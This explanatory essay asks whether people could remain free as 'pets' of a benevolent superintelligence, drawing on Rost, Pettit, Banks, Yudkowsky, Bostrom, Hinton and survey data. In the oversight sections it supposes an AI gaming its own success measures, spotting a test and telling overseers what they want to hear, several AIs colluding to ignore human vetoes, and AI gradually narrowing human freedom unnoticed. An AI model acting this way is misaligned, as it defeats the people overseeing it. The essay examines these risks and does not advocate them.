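Being unable to predict what an AI will do is inconvenient, but people can still hold it to account afterwards, as they can a surgeon who changes the plan halfway through an operation. If they cannot follow its reasons but know it is trying to prevent floods, they can judge it by counting the floods. If they do not understand its aims either, they cannot tell its failures from its successes.

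People who cannot understand an AI can still say that the hum keeps them awake. Pettit's account requires that power track people's interests as those people judge them, and they do not need to understand it to know that they are tired. However, they cannot assess the AI's reply, so if it says that the hum is regrettable but necessary, they can only believe it or not.

### Doctors, courts and central banks

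People already accept many decisions they do not understand. Few patients could check the reasoning behind a cancer treatment, and few borrowers could explain why the central bank has raised interest rates. If people can be free while relying on these experts, relying on a more capable AI might seem to make no important difference.

People can be free while relying on experts they don't understand partly because other people do understand those experts. A patient can get a second opinion, and a court can hear from other doctors if the treatment goes wrong. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) makes the same point about political institutions. Most readers may give up on a judge's 200-page opinion, but a sufficiently diligent one could follow it because the judge has the same kind of mind. Legislators can ask their own economists whether a central bank is meeting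 its inflation target, question its officials in public, and replace its leaders or change its mandate.

Rost distinguishes incomprehension from opacity, in which people cannot get access to the reasoning. His example of opacity is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether offenders will commit further crimes. Its developer kept its workings a trade secret. In 2016, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using it in sentencing if they were warned about its limits. Researchers later found that it predicted reoffending no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. Better disclosure could have solved the secrecy problem because the program was a simple statistical model, but no disclosure would help people follow reasoning that human minds cannot perform.

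Rost then considers an AI with much less power than the one in the pet scenario. It has a limited job, such as checking compliance with treaties, and humans can legally override it and must periodically renew its mandate. He still finds structural failures on four of his six tests for good government. He argues that transparency, questioning and sanctions all weaken together under a superintelligence, because they all depend on overseers being able to judge its performance. At a central bank, one check can be weak without weakening the others, since legislators can still question and replace the bank's leaders even if its reasoning is obscure.

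A critic could say that Rost chose tests that a superintelligence was bound to fail, since they come from theories about governments that citizens can understand. Rost replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, so he did not choose tests that everything fails. This shows that the tests are useful for judging human institutions, but not that an authority beyond human understanding must satisfy them. Rost also accepts that someone who judged governments purely by results might judge a superintelligence more favourably.

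The philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by obeying it than by deciding for themselves. A hiker who wants to get home alive can follow a mountain guide without understanding how the guide judges the snow. She only needs evidence that people who follow the guide get home safely.

Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of AI authority, but sees two difficulties. If an AI reshapes the world, it is hard to know what would have happened without it, and the AI may understand the measures of its own success well enough to influence them. Also, a guide's good record shows only that her advice is worth taking. The philosopher David Estlund calls it a fallacy to conclude that someone should be the boss because they are an expert.

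Accurate decisions may not even seem legitimate to the people subject to them. Abiri (2026) argues in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* that correct outcomes look arbitrary to people who cannot tell why a system acted, and that they need either reasons or credible substitutes for reasons. This is partly a psychological claim, which researchers can test by asking people about AI decisions in government. Even if people were happy with such decisions, Pettit would still ask whether they could overturn them.

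### A vote on the water supply

Suppose a town has the right to reject any plan the AI makes for its water supply. The AI proposes to close the old river intake, pump from deep underground and flood a meadow that many people are fond of. The river looks healthy. The AI explains that the plan will prevent a shortage in about fifteen years, but its forecast depends on interactions between soil, weather and industry that no human can follow.

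The town asks its own engineers to review this plan and all later ones. Suppose that one plan in 100 is actually bad for the town. The engineers, who are well out of their depth, object to 60 per cent of the bad plans and 40 per cent of the good ones. Over 100 plans, they will on average object to 0.6 bad plans and 39.6 good ones. When they object, the chance that the plan is bad is therefore

0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 39.6) ≈ 1.5 per cent.

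The objection raises the chance that the plan is bad only from 1 per cent to 1.5 per cent, so sensible voters will usually approve it anyway. The town could go for decades without using its veto, even though the AI has never threatened or deceived anyone. If the engineers understood enough to catch 95 per cent of the bad plans and object to only 5 per cent of the good ones, an objection would mean a 16 per cent chance that something was wrong, which would be enough to justify a delay.

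The veto can be useful even with the confused engineers. If the town rejected every plan they disliked, it would lose 66 good plans for every bad one it stopped. Losing that many is far too much for ordinary plumbing, but may be worthwhile for a decision that could permanently ruin the town, such as diverting its only river. People who understand very little could reasonably keep a veto over a few irreversible decisions and leave everything else to the AI.

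All this assumes they know how often the AI's plans are bad. They would have to estimate that from past results, which raises Rost's difficulty with track records. If the AI's aims changed, the old estimate would no longer apply, and they might have no way to notice.

The vote also lets the AI choose the options. Suppose the existing supply will soon mean 60 days of rationing a year, the AI's plan would mean 40, and another plan that the AI has not mentioned would mean 10. The town votes for the AI's plan and is happy with the result. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) describes domination roughly as one party controlling another's information or circumstances so thoroughly that the other chooses what the first wants, whatever the chooser's own values. A benevolent AI would presumably mention the 10-day plan unless it had a good reason not to, but the voters could not judge that reason even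 if they knew about the plan.

Whether these voters are free in Pettit's sense depends on why the AI obeys them. If it could not go ahead without their approval, they would have real control over their water, however little they understood. If it merely chose to respect the vote, they would be like the horse with the loose reins. Failing to understand the AI does not by itself make people dominated, but it makes the control they still have less useful, which gives them a reason to stop using it and perhaps to give it up.

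### Explainers, vetoes and exits

One remedy would be to put a chain of intermediaries between people and the AI, such as weaker AI systems or enhanced humans like those in the housecat commenter's other future. Each would understand a little more than the one below it and pass explanations down. But explanations lose something at every step. If each step kept 90 per cent of what mattered, ten steps would keep about 35 per cent, and the people at the bottom would not know which parts were missing.

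The explainers could do better by checking the AI's work instead of translating it. Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku, so a weaker mind can sometimes supervise a stronger one. People can also learn a lot about a decision without following every step. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) gives the example of Robodebt, an automated Australian system for recovering welfare payments. Explaining its decisions showed that it applied rules it should not have applied.

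The same paper recommends asking how a decision would have changed if one morally irrelevant fact, such as a person's race, had been different. The townspeople could ask what water plan the AI would offer an otherwise identical town that had voted against its last proposal. They could understand the answer without knowing hydrology. They would still need someone they trusted to run the test, because an AI that recognised the test might tell them what they wanted to hear.

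Rost suggests having several superintelligent systems check one another. People might then judge between them as a jury judges between opposing expert witnesses. This would help if at least one system had a reason to expose the others' mistakes and people could act on what it told them. If the systems could all agree to ignore people's judgments, those judgments would be only advice.

Rost considers several reasons why a much more capable AI might obey a human veto. It might value obedience, but then developers would already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. It might be built so that it cannot disobey, but nobody has demonstrated this for a system of that ability. It might be too weak to get round the veto, but then it would not be superintelligent. He also leaves open the possibility that an AI might decide for itself that accepting correction helps it keep people's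 trust and govern well. Sparrow would presumably say that people would then depend on the AI's approval of the veto.

Humans have sometimes given up great power voluntarily. In 458 BC, Cincinnatus became dictator of Rome to deal with a military emergency, ended it in sixteen days and resigned at once. But a Roman dictator had a six-month term and had to keep living among other Romans, who could retaliate if he overstayed. An AI would have no peers who could do this. Rost also expects elected bodies to hand over more and more decisions because the AI decides better, so that its limited mandate grows through legal votes.

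A formal right to object can also be weaker than it looks. In 2012, twelve national parliaments used a European Union procedure to object to a proposed law on collective action, such as strikes. The European Commission had to review the proposal but was free to keep it. The Commission did not accept the parliaments' objections. It withdrew the proposal, but said it did so because member governments did not support it.

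People need less understanding to use a right to leave than to evaluate an explanation or use a veto. They can compare life in two places without knowing why either ruler acts as it does, so a right to leave might work even for people who cannot understand an AI's aims. But they would need somewhere to go, and in the pet scenario the AI's power extends everywhere. Even a reserve for people who want to live without the AI's help would exist only with its permission.

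If there were several AI rulers, people could move between them. This would protect a person from a particular ruler she disliked, but it would give her little influence over how any of them ruled. An employer treats workers better when they can leave because it loses something if they go. An AI that did not need its human residents would lose nothing when they left, unless it happened to want them.

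### Would a good God be welcome?

Philosophers of religion have considered a ruler that would be even more powerful and could never turn bad. In *Should We Want God to Exist?*, Kahane (2011) asks whether people should want God to exist. He explores the view that they should not, which he calls anti-theism. He finds it suggested in some remarks by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who hoped that there was no God. An anti-theist can accept that God is perfectly good and still think that God's existence would make some things worse.

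Kahane's argument about God in *Is Anti-Theism Incoherent?* closely resembles the worries about AI. Kahane argues that if God knows everything, nobody has complete privacy, and that people in God's world could never be fully independent, be God's moral equals, or fully understand the universe. God would do nothing wrong in causing these losses, because they follow from what God is. Similarly, people could lose something by living under an AI even if it never misused its power.

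Luck objects to Sparrow's argument by replacing "a friendly superintelligence" with "God". All of Sparrow's reasons still seem to apply: God would mean well, people could not overthrow God, and they could hardly look God in the eye as an equal. Anyone who accepts the argument about AI must therefore hope that God does not exist, or find a relevant difference. Luck expects people who want God to exist to reject one of Sparrow's premises instead. Nagel would have no such reason to reject a premise, so the comparison will persuade only readers who already want a good God to exist.

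A benevolent AI would differ from God in several ways. Believers usually take goodness to be part of what "God" means, while an AI's goodness would result from an engineering project that could go wrong. Penner (2015), in *Personal Anti-Theism and the Meaningful Life Argument*, notes that God, as creator, sets the purposes that creatures flourish by fulfilling. An AI did not create humans, so it would have no similar claim to set their purposes unless it had bred or redesigned them. People can also choose whether to build a superintelligence, but they have no such choice about whether God exists.

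Kahane suggests that some people's deepest projects depend on independence, privacy and understanding, so a world with God in it could take the meaning out of their lives. Penner develops this suggestion into an argument that he ultimately rejects, but the argument helps show how much the loss of freedom under an AI may depend on the person. Someone who wants above all to run her own affairs might lose far more than someone happy to live as the family pet Wozniak describes.

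Kahane draws two distinctions that are easy to confuse. A future might be worse in one respect, such as freedom, and still be better overall. It might also be better for the world as a whole and worse for a particular person. Sparrow makes a strong case that a pet loses one kind of freedom, but his conclusion that nobody should want a friendly superintelligence is about the future overall, so it also requires that the loss outweigh what people would gain in health, safety and everything else. Someone might accept that the gains are greater and still hope that nobody builds the AI. Luck and Ellerby (2012), writing about the same debate over God, discuss the principle that people should not hope for what they think is worse, which would count against this hope.

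One argument tries to avoid weighing gains against losses. Klaas Kraay and Chris Dragos reason that a perfectly good God would allow something bad only for a greater good, so any drawbacks of God's existence must be worth it. A supporter of the pet scenario could similarly say that a truly benevolent AI would take away people's freedom only if they would be better off without it.

Kahane replies that God's goodness guarantees only that God chooses well among the worlds that have God in them, not that those worlds are better than worlds without God. Suppose that life in a town would rate 50 out of 100 under an AI's worst plan and 80 under its best. The AI's benevolence ensures that the town gets 80. People there should be glad to have the AI if life without it would rate 30, but if life without it would rate 90, they are worse off with the AI, however benevolent it is.

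## Would a comfortable life without power over the future be a good life?

The case for accepting life as a pet starts with how bad many lives are now. The United Nations estimates that 4.8 million children died before the age of five in 2023, mostly from preventable causes. By the World Bank's count, about 800 million people live on less than $3 a day. A benevolent superintelligence could presumably end nearly all of this, along with most other disease, and it could stop any war it chose to. A mother whose child lives because of it might think that losing humanity's control over the future matters little by comparison.

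Someone who lost power over the future might have had very little of it to begin with. Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Most people live under laws they had no part in writing, and those who live well do so mainly because of their health, family, friends and work. If a good life is possible with almost no say over the course of history, it might be possible with none. A woman who now works two jobs would gain some control over her own life, since she could spend her days as she liked.

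One reply is that voters together have a power that none of them has alone. Sixty million people can vote out a president, but in the pet scenario they could not remove the AIs in charge. People differ in how much they value this power. Most colonies took independence when they could get it, but Bermudians voted against it by about three to one in 1995. They already ran most of their own affairs, though, and could hold another vote later.

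### Life in the Culture

Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) argues that almost no one has set out a positive vision of what comes after superintelligence. The most developed favourable picture is still the fictional one in Banks's Culture novels. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a civilisation of thirty trillion people, most of them living on enormous artificial rings in space. Superintelligent Minds run the rings and the starships. People live for 350 to 400 years, can switch off pain, and have glands that release drugs into the blood on command. They have no money or laws, and their work is indistinguishable from a hobby. Murderers are offered treatment, and a drone follows them for the rest of their lives to make sure they never kill again.

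It is debatable whether the Culture's humans are pets. Anyone can propose a referendum on anything, and every citizen, human or machine, has one vote. But machines usually carry out the results, and humans act more as liaison officers. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Minds as governing. Banks gives humans aboard starships a status "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites", though he adds that even the most arrogant ships at least pretend to listen when their guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova. A forum post, *The Culture novels as a dystopia*, calls the Minds' control absolute and the humans closer to pets than to independent agents. The humans can at least leave for another civilisation, but they lose the Culture's technology if they do.

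Banks also suggested ways such a society might notice that something was wrong. Changing sex is easy in the Culture, so if life were better for women, the number of women would grow until people did something about it. If everybody chose to spend most of their time drugged, that would be a sign that reality needed improving. People can send such signals without understanding the Minds, and a benevolent AI could act on them.

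In an interview with Roberts (2014), Banks called the Culture the place "we might hope to get to" once humanity had dealt with its stupidities. But he gave its citizens one desire that luxury could not satisfy, the desire to feel useful. They satisfy it second-hand through Contact, the section that deals with other civilisations and often tries to improve them. At its worst, he told Roberts, this is like the lady of the manor taking baskets of bread to the villagers. The Culture is useful as a sympathetic writer's guess at what people would still miss, but it is not evidence about how real AI would behave, because a novelist can simply decide that the machines are kind.

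### An extra lion

In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that life in Banks's Culture is spoiled because the Minds do not need the humans, but "the humans need to be needed". He compares the Culture to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children help the lion Aslan defeat a witch he could have defeated without them. Culture humans who go on dangerous missions are in the same position as the children, since a Mind could do the job better. He also complains that the Culture's games are very complicated but have no lasting consequences, and that people who want something ask a Mind instead of working out how to get it.

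Yudkowsky asks readers whether they would prefer to have the same health, wealth and lifespan with no Minds around. An imaginary opponent in his essay protests that nobody could remove the Minds and keep everything else. Yudkowsky takes this as an admission that the Minds are a drawback people accept to get the other benefits. That seems right, but some drawbacks are worth accepting, and someone with an incurable cancer would probably accept this one.

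Yudkowsky wanted the first superintelligence to have no feelings or other signs of being a person, so that it would not become a new main character, and he wanted humans to grow gradually into Minds themselves. A commenter pointed out that at least one person in six billion would want to grow as fast as possible, and would soon overshadow everybody else. Preventing this would require somebody to enforce a limit on people's intelligence.

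Yudkowsky also rejects Contact's charity as a justification for the Culture, because a society that lives to rescue others has nothing left to do once nobody needs rescuing. He says that life in the Culture must either be good enough to justify itself or change. A supporter of the pet scenario could agree. If an evening with friends is worth having for its own sake now, it would not obviously lose that value because a Mind ran society.

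### Too much help

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (2009) explains how help could make people's choices stop mattering. Suppose an AI ensures that a man has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that he will earn $999,750, so it gives him $250. He would have had the same million without working, because the AI would have made up whatever he lacked, even though he seems to have earned 99.975 per cent of it himself. If a second AI instead gave him $1,000,000 whatever he did and let him keep his earnings, his work would still increase how much he had.

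| | First AI tops him up to $1,000,000 | Second AI gives him $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| He works and earns $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| He does nothing | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Difference his work makes | $0 | $999,750 |

The second AI gives him 4,000 times as much as the first but interferes less with his life, because it doesn't give him less when he earns money himself. The first AI's support resembles a welfare benefit that shrinks by a dollar for every dollar the claimant earns.

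Help can also be so reliable that people stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do. Yudkowsky rejects the idea of an AI that pretends to be unreliable to keep people trying, because people want to steer their lives and not merely believe that they do. Many people would refuse the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary experience machine, which supplies pleasant illusions, for the same reason.

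His tentative solution is for the AI to improve the rules of the world and then stop meddling. People could then learn the rules and plan around them, as engineers do with gravity, instead of asking the AI for exceptions. The AI might abolish infectious disease but let a badly run restaurant go bankrupt. One commenter doubted that good rules could be as simple as gravity. A rule that no child ever drowns, for example, would require something that can recognise children and water and act in time, so people would again be living with a mind that intervenes in their lives.

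This objection depends more on how an AI uses its power than on how much it has. People might still run their own lives even if they couldn't understand an AI's aims, as long as it treated them predictably and let their choices have consequences. Some of them would then ruin their lives. A benevolent AI might not allow that, but the more it protected people from their mistakes, the less difference their decisions would make.

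The blog essay *The Solved World* argues that letting people run some areas themselves would not help, because an AI that decides how much difficulty is good for them has only built them an enclosure. That may well be a reason to call them unfree, as Sparrow would, but it is a weaker reason to think they would live badly. Hikers can get lost in a nature reserve and be proud of finding their way out, even though they know somebody else drew its boundary.

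### From acting to receiving

The philosopher John Danaher worries about what constant help would do to people's characters. His paper *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019) relies on a distinction between moral agents, who can act for reasons and take responsibility for what they do, and moral patients, whose interests count whether or not they can do those things. Most adults are both, while a baby or a cat is only a patient.

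Danaher argues that liberal societies depend on people who are able and willing to act as responsible agents. Machines that work, choose and solve problems for people make them less able and less willing to do so, and could turn them into mere recipients of benefits. This could happen without superintelligence or malicious machines. The pet scenario is an extreme case because the machines do everything important, and do it better than people.

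Studies of unemployed people and lottery winners offer some evidence about whether such a life would be good. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory had closed. The villagers had far more free time, but borrowing from the library roughly halved. They were also poor and anxious, which the pets of a benevolent AI would not be. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini (2020) found that Swedes who had won large lottery prizes were more satisfied with their lives than comparable people who had won little, even more than a decade later. This suggests that unearned comfort does not usually make people miserable. But the winners could still take a job, and their country still needed people to work.

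Danaher is fairly hopeful about a life of leisure. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he suggests that people could flourish by spending most of their time on games and other low-stakes activities. He draws on the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined playing a game as a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. Golfers, for example, could carry the ball to the hole by hand, but they choose to use clubs. Games also leave some room for moral agency, because players can cheat, encourage or forgive one another. On his account, games and friends could supply much of a good life, but they would not restore people's responsibility for how society runs.

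### Games, art, friends and family

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) imagines a "solved world", in which technology can do anything people need done. Besides losing paid work, people would have less reason to exercise if a pill kept them fit, or to shop if an AI knew their tastes better than they did. Even some of the work of raising a child would be pointless if a robot did it better.

Bostrom nevertheless thinks such a life could be very good. People could have great pleasure, which he warns readers not to dismiss, and richer experiences than anyone has now. They could do things for their own sake and set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do. They could also give one another reasons to act. For example, a bride may want her brother to sing at her wedding even if a machine has a better voice. Religious rites and promises to the dead may also require a particular person.

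Humans who fully controlled their superintelligent machines would have as little need to cook, study or work as humans kept as pets, so they would face Bostrom's problem of purposelessness too. This problem is therefore a poor objection to the pet scenario if the alternative is an equally rich future with humans in charge. But those humans would still have one serious task, deciding what the machines should do.

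People seem to keep playing games after machines become better at them. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still play chess. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, retired in 2019, citing AI's unbeatable strength as a reason, but most players never expected to be the best in the world. Yudkowsky objects instead that a life of games leaves nothing behind, and even excellent games would not be enough for anyone who shares that objection.

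Art would probably survive in the same way, though artists might be less ambitious. Banks told Roberts that people in the Culture make art because they enjoy it, not to prove their brilliance, since they know almost any Mind could do it better. An amateur watercolourist might be happy with this, but it would be hard on somebody who wanted to write the novel of the century.

Friendship and family are the strongest reasons to think such a life could be good, because people would still need each other, which answers Yudkowsky's point about being needed. A Mind may not need anyone, but a friend who has just lost her husband does, and she wants someone who knew him. How friends treat each other also has lasting consequences for them both. But an AI could weaken even these relationships by being a more patient companion, or, as with the $250 top-up, by correcting every parental mistake so smoothly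 that it made no difference who the parents were.

Whether these things would be enough depends on the person. A grandfather who lives for his family and his allotment might lose almost nothing. A researcher who has spent thirty years trying to cure malaria would be delighted to see it gone, but might find nothing to replace the work.

### What is wrong with keeping a pet?

Some people think that even a good owner does something wrong by keeping an animal as a pet. In *The case against pets* (2016), the law professor Gary Francione and Anna Charlton, who live with rescued dogs, argue that people should look after the domestic animals that already exist but stop breeding more. They object partly because animals are property, which lets an owner decide how much an animal's interests count. But they would still object if the law changed, because humans bred dogs to depend on them for food, exercise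 and company, and dogs, unlike children, never outgrow that dependence.

If an AI treated humans as Francione and Charlton recommend treating dogs, it would look after everyone alive but allow no more births, and humanity would die out. But humans, unlike pugs, have lived without keepers before, so the same concern about lifelong dependence could favour releasing people instead, at least until the AI had bred them to need care.

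In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka argue that dependence is not in itself a problem. They point out that all humans depend on others at some stages of life and can do so without losing their dignity. They borrow the idea of dependent agency from writers on disability. A person with a severe intellectual disability can help to shape her own life if someone who knows her well pays attention to what she wants. A dog can likewise show which walk it prefers and whose company it likes. Donaldson and Kymlicka want domestic animals to count as citizens, with humans representing their interests when a community makes decisions.

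An attentive AI could treat people in this way. It might notice that a woman sleeps badly and stop its machines from humming at night. But if a dog's owner misreads it, a vet or a neighbour can object, whereas nobody could overrule the AI if it misread the woman. Many humans also want a say in how they are governed, which no dog does, as far as anyone can tell. An AI that paid attention to people's wishes would have to notice this. By the standard of *Zoopolis*, it should then give them some real political power, and they would begin to stop being pets.

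Donaldson and Kymlicka propose something closer to sovereignty for wild animals. They argue that wild communities should keep their territory and run their own lives, and that humans should help only in ways that do not undermine this. An AI that treated humans this way would resemble Tegmark's gatekeeper, or Yudkowsky's maker of better rules. It would probably let people suffer some harms that a pet owner would prevent.

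### Hinton's mothers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, prefers to compare humans with babies. In August 2025, he told a conference in Las Vegas that trying to keep AI submissive would fail because it would be much smarter than people. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton proposed giving AI "maternal instincts" so that it would care about people even when it was more powerful than them. Hinton said the only example he knew of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He admitted that he did not know how to build such instincts.

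Hinton sees AI with maternal instincts toward people as the only good outcome available. "If it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me," he said. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) also reports that he compared AI to a cute tiger cub, which people should worry about unless they are very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. He was still defending the maternal idea that December, according to *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025).

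According to a column on TechCentral.ie, the philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal care depends on a chemistry and physiology that computers lack. This is a reason to doubt that Hinton's plan would work, but it does not show that people would live badly if it did.

Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher and a longtime friend of Hinton's, spoke at the same conference and told CNN that this framing was wrong. She called for "human-centered AI that preserves human dignity and human agency", and said that no human should be asked to give up their dignity or choose to do so, which rules out the bargain even for people who would accept it willingly.

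Li and Hinton are partly talking about different machines. Li called AI a tool, and people can insist on staying in charge of a tool. Hinton was talking about systems that nobody could stay in charge of, and Li's principle does not explain what people should do if such systems arrive. Hinton's comparison also has a weakness, because a baby can make its mother get up at three in the morning but cannot decide where the family lives. An AI that also had a mother's wish to see her children grow up would try to make humans more independent, while one without that wish would keep them dependent for ever. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI in 2023, suggested at the conference that people should aim for collaborative relationships with AI instead.

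### Compared with what?

The disagreement between Hinton and Li shows how much depends on the alternative. Suppose that somebody scores four futures from 0 to 100 for welfare, and again for self-rule, meaning people's power over their own lives and their society. If *w* is the weight she gives to self-rule, between 0 and 1, the value of each future is

(1 − *w*) × welfare + *w* × self-rule.

All the scores in the table are invented.

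| Future | Welfare | Self-rule | Value if *w* = 0.2 | Value if *w* = 0.5 | Value if *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet scenario | 90 | 10 | 74 | 50 | 18 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human dictator | 40 | 20 | 36 | 30 | 22 |
| No superintelligence | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

With these scores, being a pet is better than extinction at every weight, and better than living under the dictator unless *w* is above about 0.83. Life under the dictator scores slightly higher for self-rule because he needs soldiers and tax collectors, and will eventually die. If he had a superintelligence to replace the soldiers and keep him alive, his subjects' self-rule score might fall to 5, and being a pet would be better at every weight.

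The comparison with no superintelligence is much closer. The pet scenario wins only if

90 − 80*w* > 60, or *w* < 0.375.

If ordinary medicine and economic growth could raise welfare from 60 to 80 without superintelligence, *w* would have to be below about 0.17. So two people who care equally about freedom can disagree about the pet scenario if only one of them expects ordinary progress to cure cancer.

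Some people would refuse to make this calculation. Li's remark suggests that no amount of welfare could make up for lost dignity, and the formula can express this only if *w* is 1. Others might value extinction above a life in captivity, however comfortable.

Nobody choosing whether to build a superintelligence would be choosing between certain outcomes, either. Suppose that building one leads to the pet scenario with probability *p* and otherwise to extinction, while not building one gives a value of 60 for certain. Someone with *w* = 0.2 should build it only if

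74*p* > 60, or *p* > 0.81.

Even someone who gave no weight to self-rule would need *p* to be above two-thirds. These thresholds would fall if a world without superintelligence had serious dangers, such as nuclear war. But a person can think that life as a pet would be better than life today and still have good reason not to gamble on getting it.

The scores could also change after people had accepted the arrangement. In *On visions of a good future for humanity*, the economist Jakub Growiec (2026) asks what goals a superintelligence in control would need for the future to be good, and when people could come to believe that it was acting for them. He considers the possibility that AI would at first let humans decide matters less important to its goals, and only later narrow that freedom. This might happen so gradually that people wouldn't notice until it was too late.

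Suppose the pet scenario begins with a self-rule score of 30, because people still run their schools and towns. Someone who gives self-rule a weight of 0.45 values this arrangement at 63 and prefers it to a future without superintelligence, which she values at 60. Over the next forty years, the AI takes over the schools and then the towns, and self-rule falls to 10. Her welfare has not changed, but she now values the arrangement at 54 and can no longer choose the future she valued at 60.

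## Which AI futures do people say they want?

Nobody knows how most people would weigh self-rule against comfort, and the obvious way to find out is to ask them. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) came close. Tegmark and the Future of Life Institute put the questionnaire online to accompany *Life 3.0*, and in one question they asked which of the book's twelve scenarios people preferred. Respondents could choose a future in which a superior machine looked after them, because the list included the benevolent dictator and the protector god.

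The published results cover the first 14,866 respondents. Tegmark also asked them whether they wanted superintelligence at all and, separately, who should be in control if it arrived. Asking both was sensible, because someone who doesn't want superintelligence built may still have a view about who should run it.

The institute charted the answers and planned to update the charts as more people took part, but they could describe only people who chose to take the survey. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI August 2017 Newsletter* (2017) invited the institute's readers to take it, and the survey page encouraged visitors to order the book. People who found superintelligence exciting or frightening enough to follow the institute were much more likely to answer than people who had never thought about it.

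Having so many volunteers doesn't solve this problem. In a random sample of 14,866 people, chance alone would rarely put a percentage wrong by more than 0.8 points. But suppose that 30 per cent of the public want superintelligence, and that they are five times as likely as everyone else to take the survey. The share of respondents who want it would then be

(0.30 × 5) ÷ (0.30 × 5 + 0.70 × 1) ≈ 68 per cent,

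and it would stay at about 68 per cent if a million people answered. In 1936, the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected about 2.4 million postal ballots and predicted that Alf Landon would comfortably beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won about 61 per cent of the vote.

A list of favourites can also understate how many people would accept an AI ruler. Suppose 24 per cent of people want a kindly AI in charge, and they split evenly between the benevolent dictator and the protector god. Each scenario gets 12 per cent and could rank below one with 15 per cent, such as the libertarian utopia, where, in Conn's summary, property rights keep the peace between humans and superintelligences. And a person's favourite doesn't show what she would settle for instead. The commenter who thought life as a housecat might be tolerable would probably have picked something else from the list. A pollster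 would learn much more by asking a representative sample to rank all twelve scenarios.

### What Germans thought of 71 possible developments

In *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,100 people in Germany, recruited through an online panel to match the population on characteristics such as age, gender, education and employment. Each person saw 15 statements, drawn at random from a list of 71, about what AI would do within ten years. They rated how likely, how personally risky and how useful each one was, and whether it was positive or negative overall.

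All the ratings used six-point scales, which the researchers converted to −100, −60, −20, +20, +60 and +100. People gave an average overall rating of −45.8 to AI that "can no longer be controlled by humans". This is equivalent to about 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3.5 would be neutral.

The table shows some of the statements that bear most directly on the pet scenario.

| Within ten years, AI … | Likely | Risky | Useful | Overall |
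|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +19.7 | +5.2 | +31.1 | +23.8 |
| gives old people in care someone to talk to | +34.0 | −5.9 | +25.9 | +18.1 |
| decides how cities and their infrastructure are built | +21.5 | +14.3 | +19.9 | +7.7 |
| raises our standard of living | +11.5 | +18.1 | +16.7 | +3.4 |
| controls food production | +25.6 | +19.9 | +10.0 | −0.4 |
| is more intelligent than humans | +17.6 | +49.0 | +4.8 | −22.3 |
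| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +33.6 | +52.8 | −10.4 | −28.7 |
| destroys humanity | −19.8 | +42.3 | −29.4 | −43.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | +57.2 | −23.8 | −45.8 |
| makes political decisions | −17.0 | +62.8 | −31.3 | −50.2 |

People broadly welcomed what a good keeper would provide, such as health and company in old age, but disliked the power it would have. However, they were neutral about AI controlling food production and mildly in favour of AI determining how cities are built, even though deciding where to put a road or a power station is political. Perhaps they thought of building cities as engineering rather than politics.

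Small differences in the table mean little. Only about 232 people rated each statement (1,100 × 15 ÷ 71), and their answers varied so much that an average could easily be seven points too high or too low. The German respondents rated extinction slightly better than having AI make political decisions, but this doesn't show that Germans would prefer extinction. The difference is small, most respondents never saw the two statements together, and a six-point scale leaves little room to separate very bad outcomes from catastrophic ones.

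The ratings for AI raising the standard of living (+3.4) and AI increasing the wealth of many people (−9.5) are also strangely low, since hardly anyone is against many people becoming richer. Respondents may have been rating how they felt about AI having anything to do with money, or they may have doubted that the promised wealth would reach them. Brauner and colleagues accept that their method records quick reactions, not careful judgements.

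Usefulness counted for more than risk in the overall ratings. When the researchers put all the measures on a common scale, usefulness had a weight of 0.67 and risk a weight of −0.49, and the two together accounted for about 96 per cent of the differences between statements. People liked the idea of better health and disliked the idea of losing control, but nobody in the survey had to give up control to get better health. The ratings therefore don't show whether people would accept an AI ruler if it were useful enough.

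AI that explains its decisions scored only +5.6, lower than AI that is humorous. When asked to choose the most important aim for governing AI, 45.3 per cent of the German respondents picked human control and supervision, and 13.0 per cent picked transparency. So they seem to care more about controlling AI than about understanding it, though they would probably find it difficult to control AI without understanding it.

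### Should anyone build a superintelligence?

People who dislike the idea of an AI ruler can still want companies to build superintelligence if they think humans will stay in charge of it. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. Respondents read short descriptions of "expert-level" and "superhuman" AI and answered questions about the benefits and risks of both.

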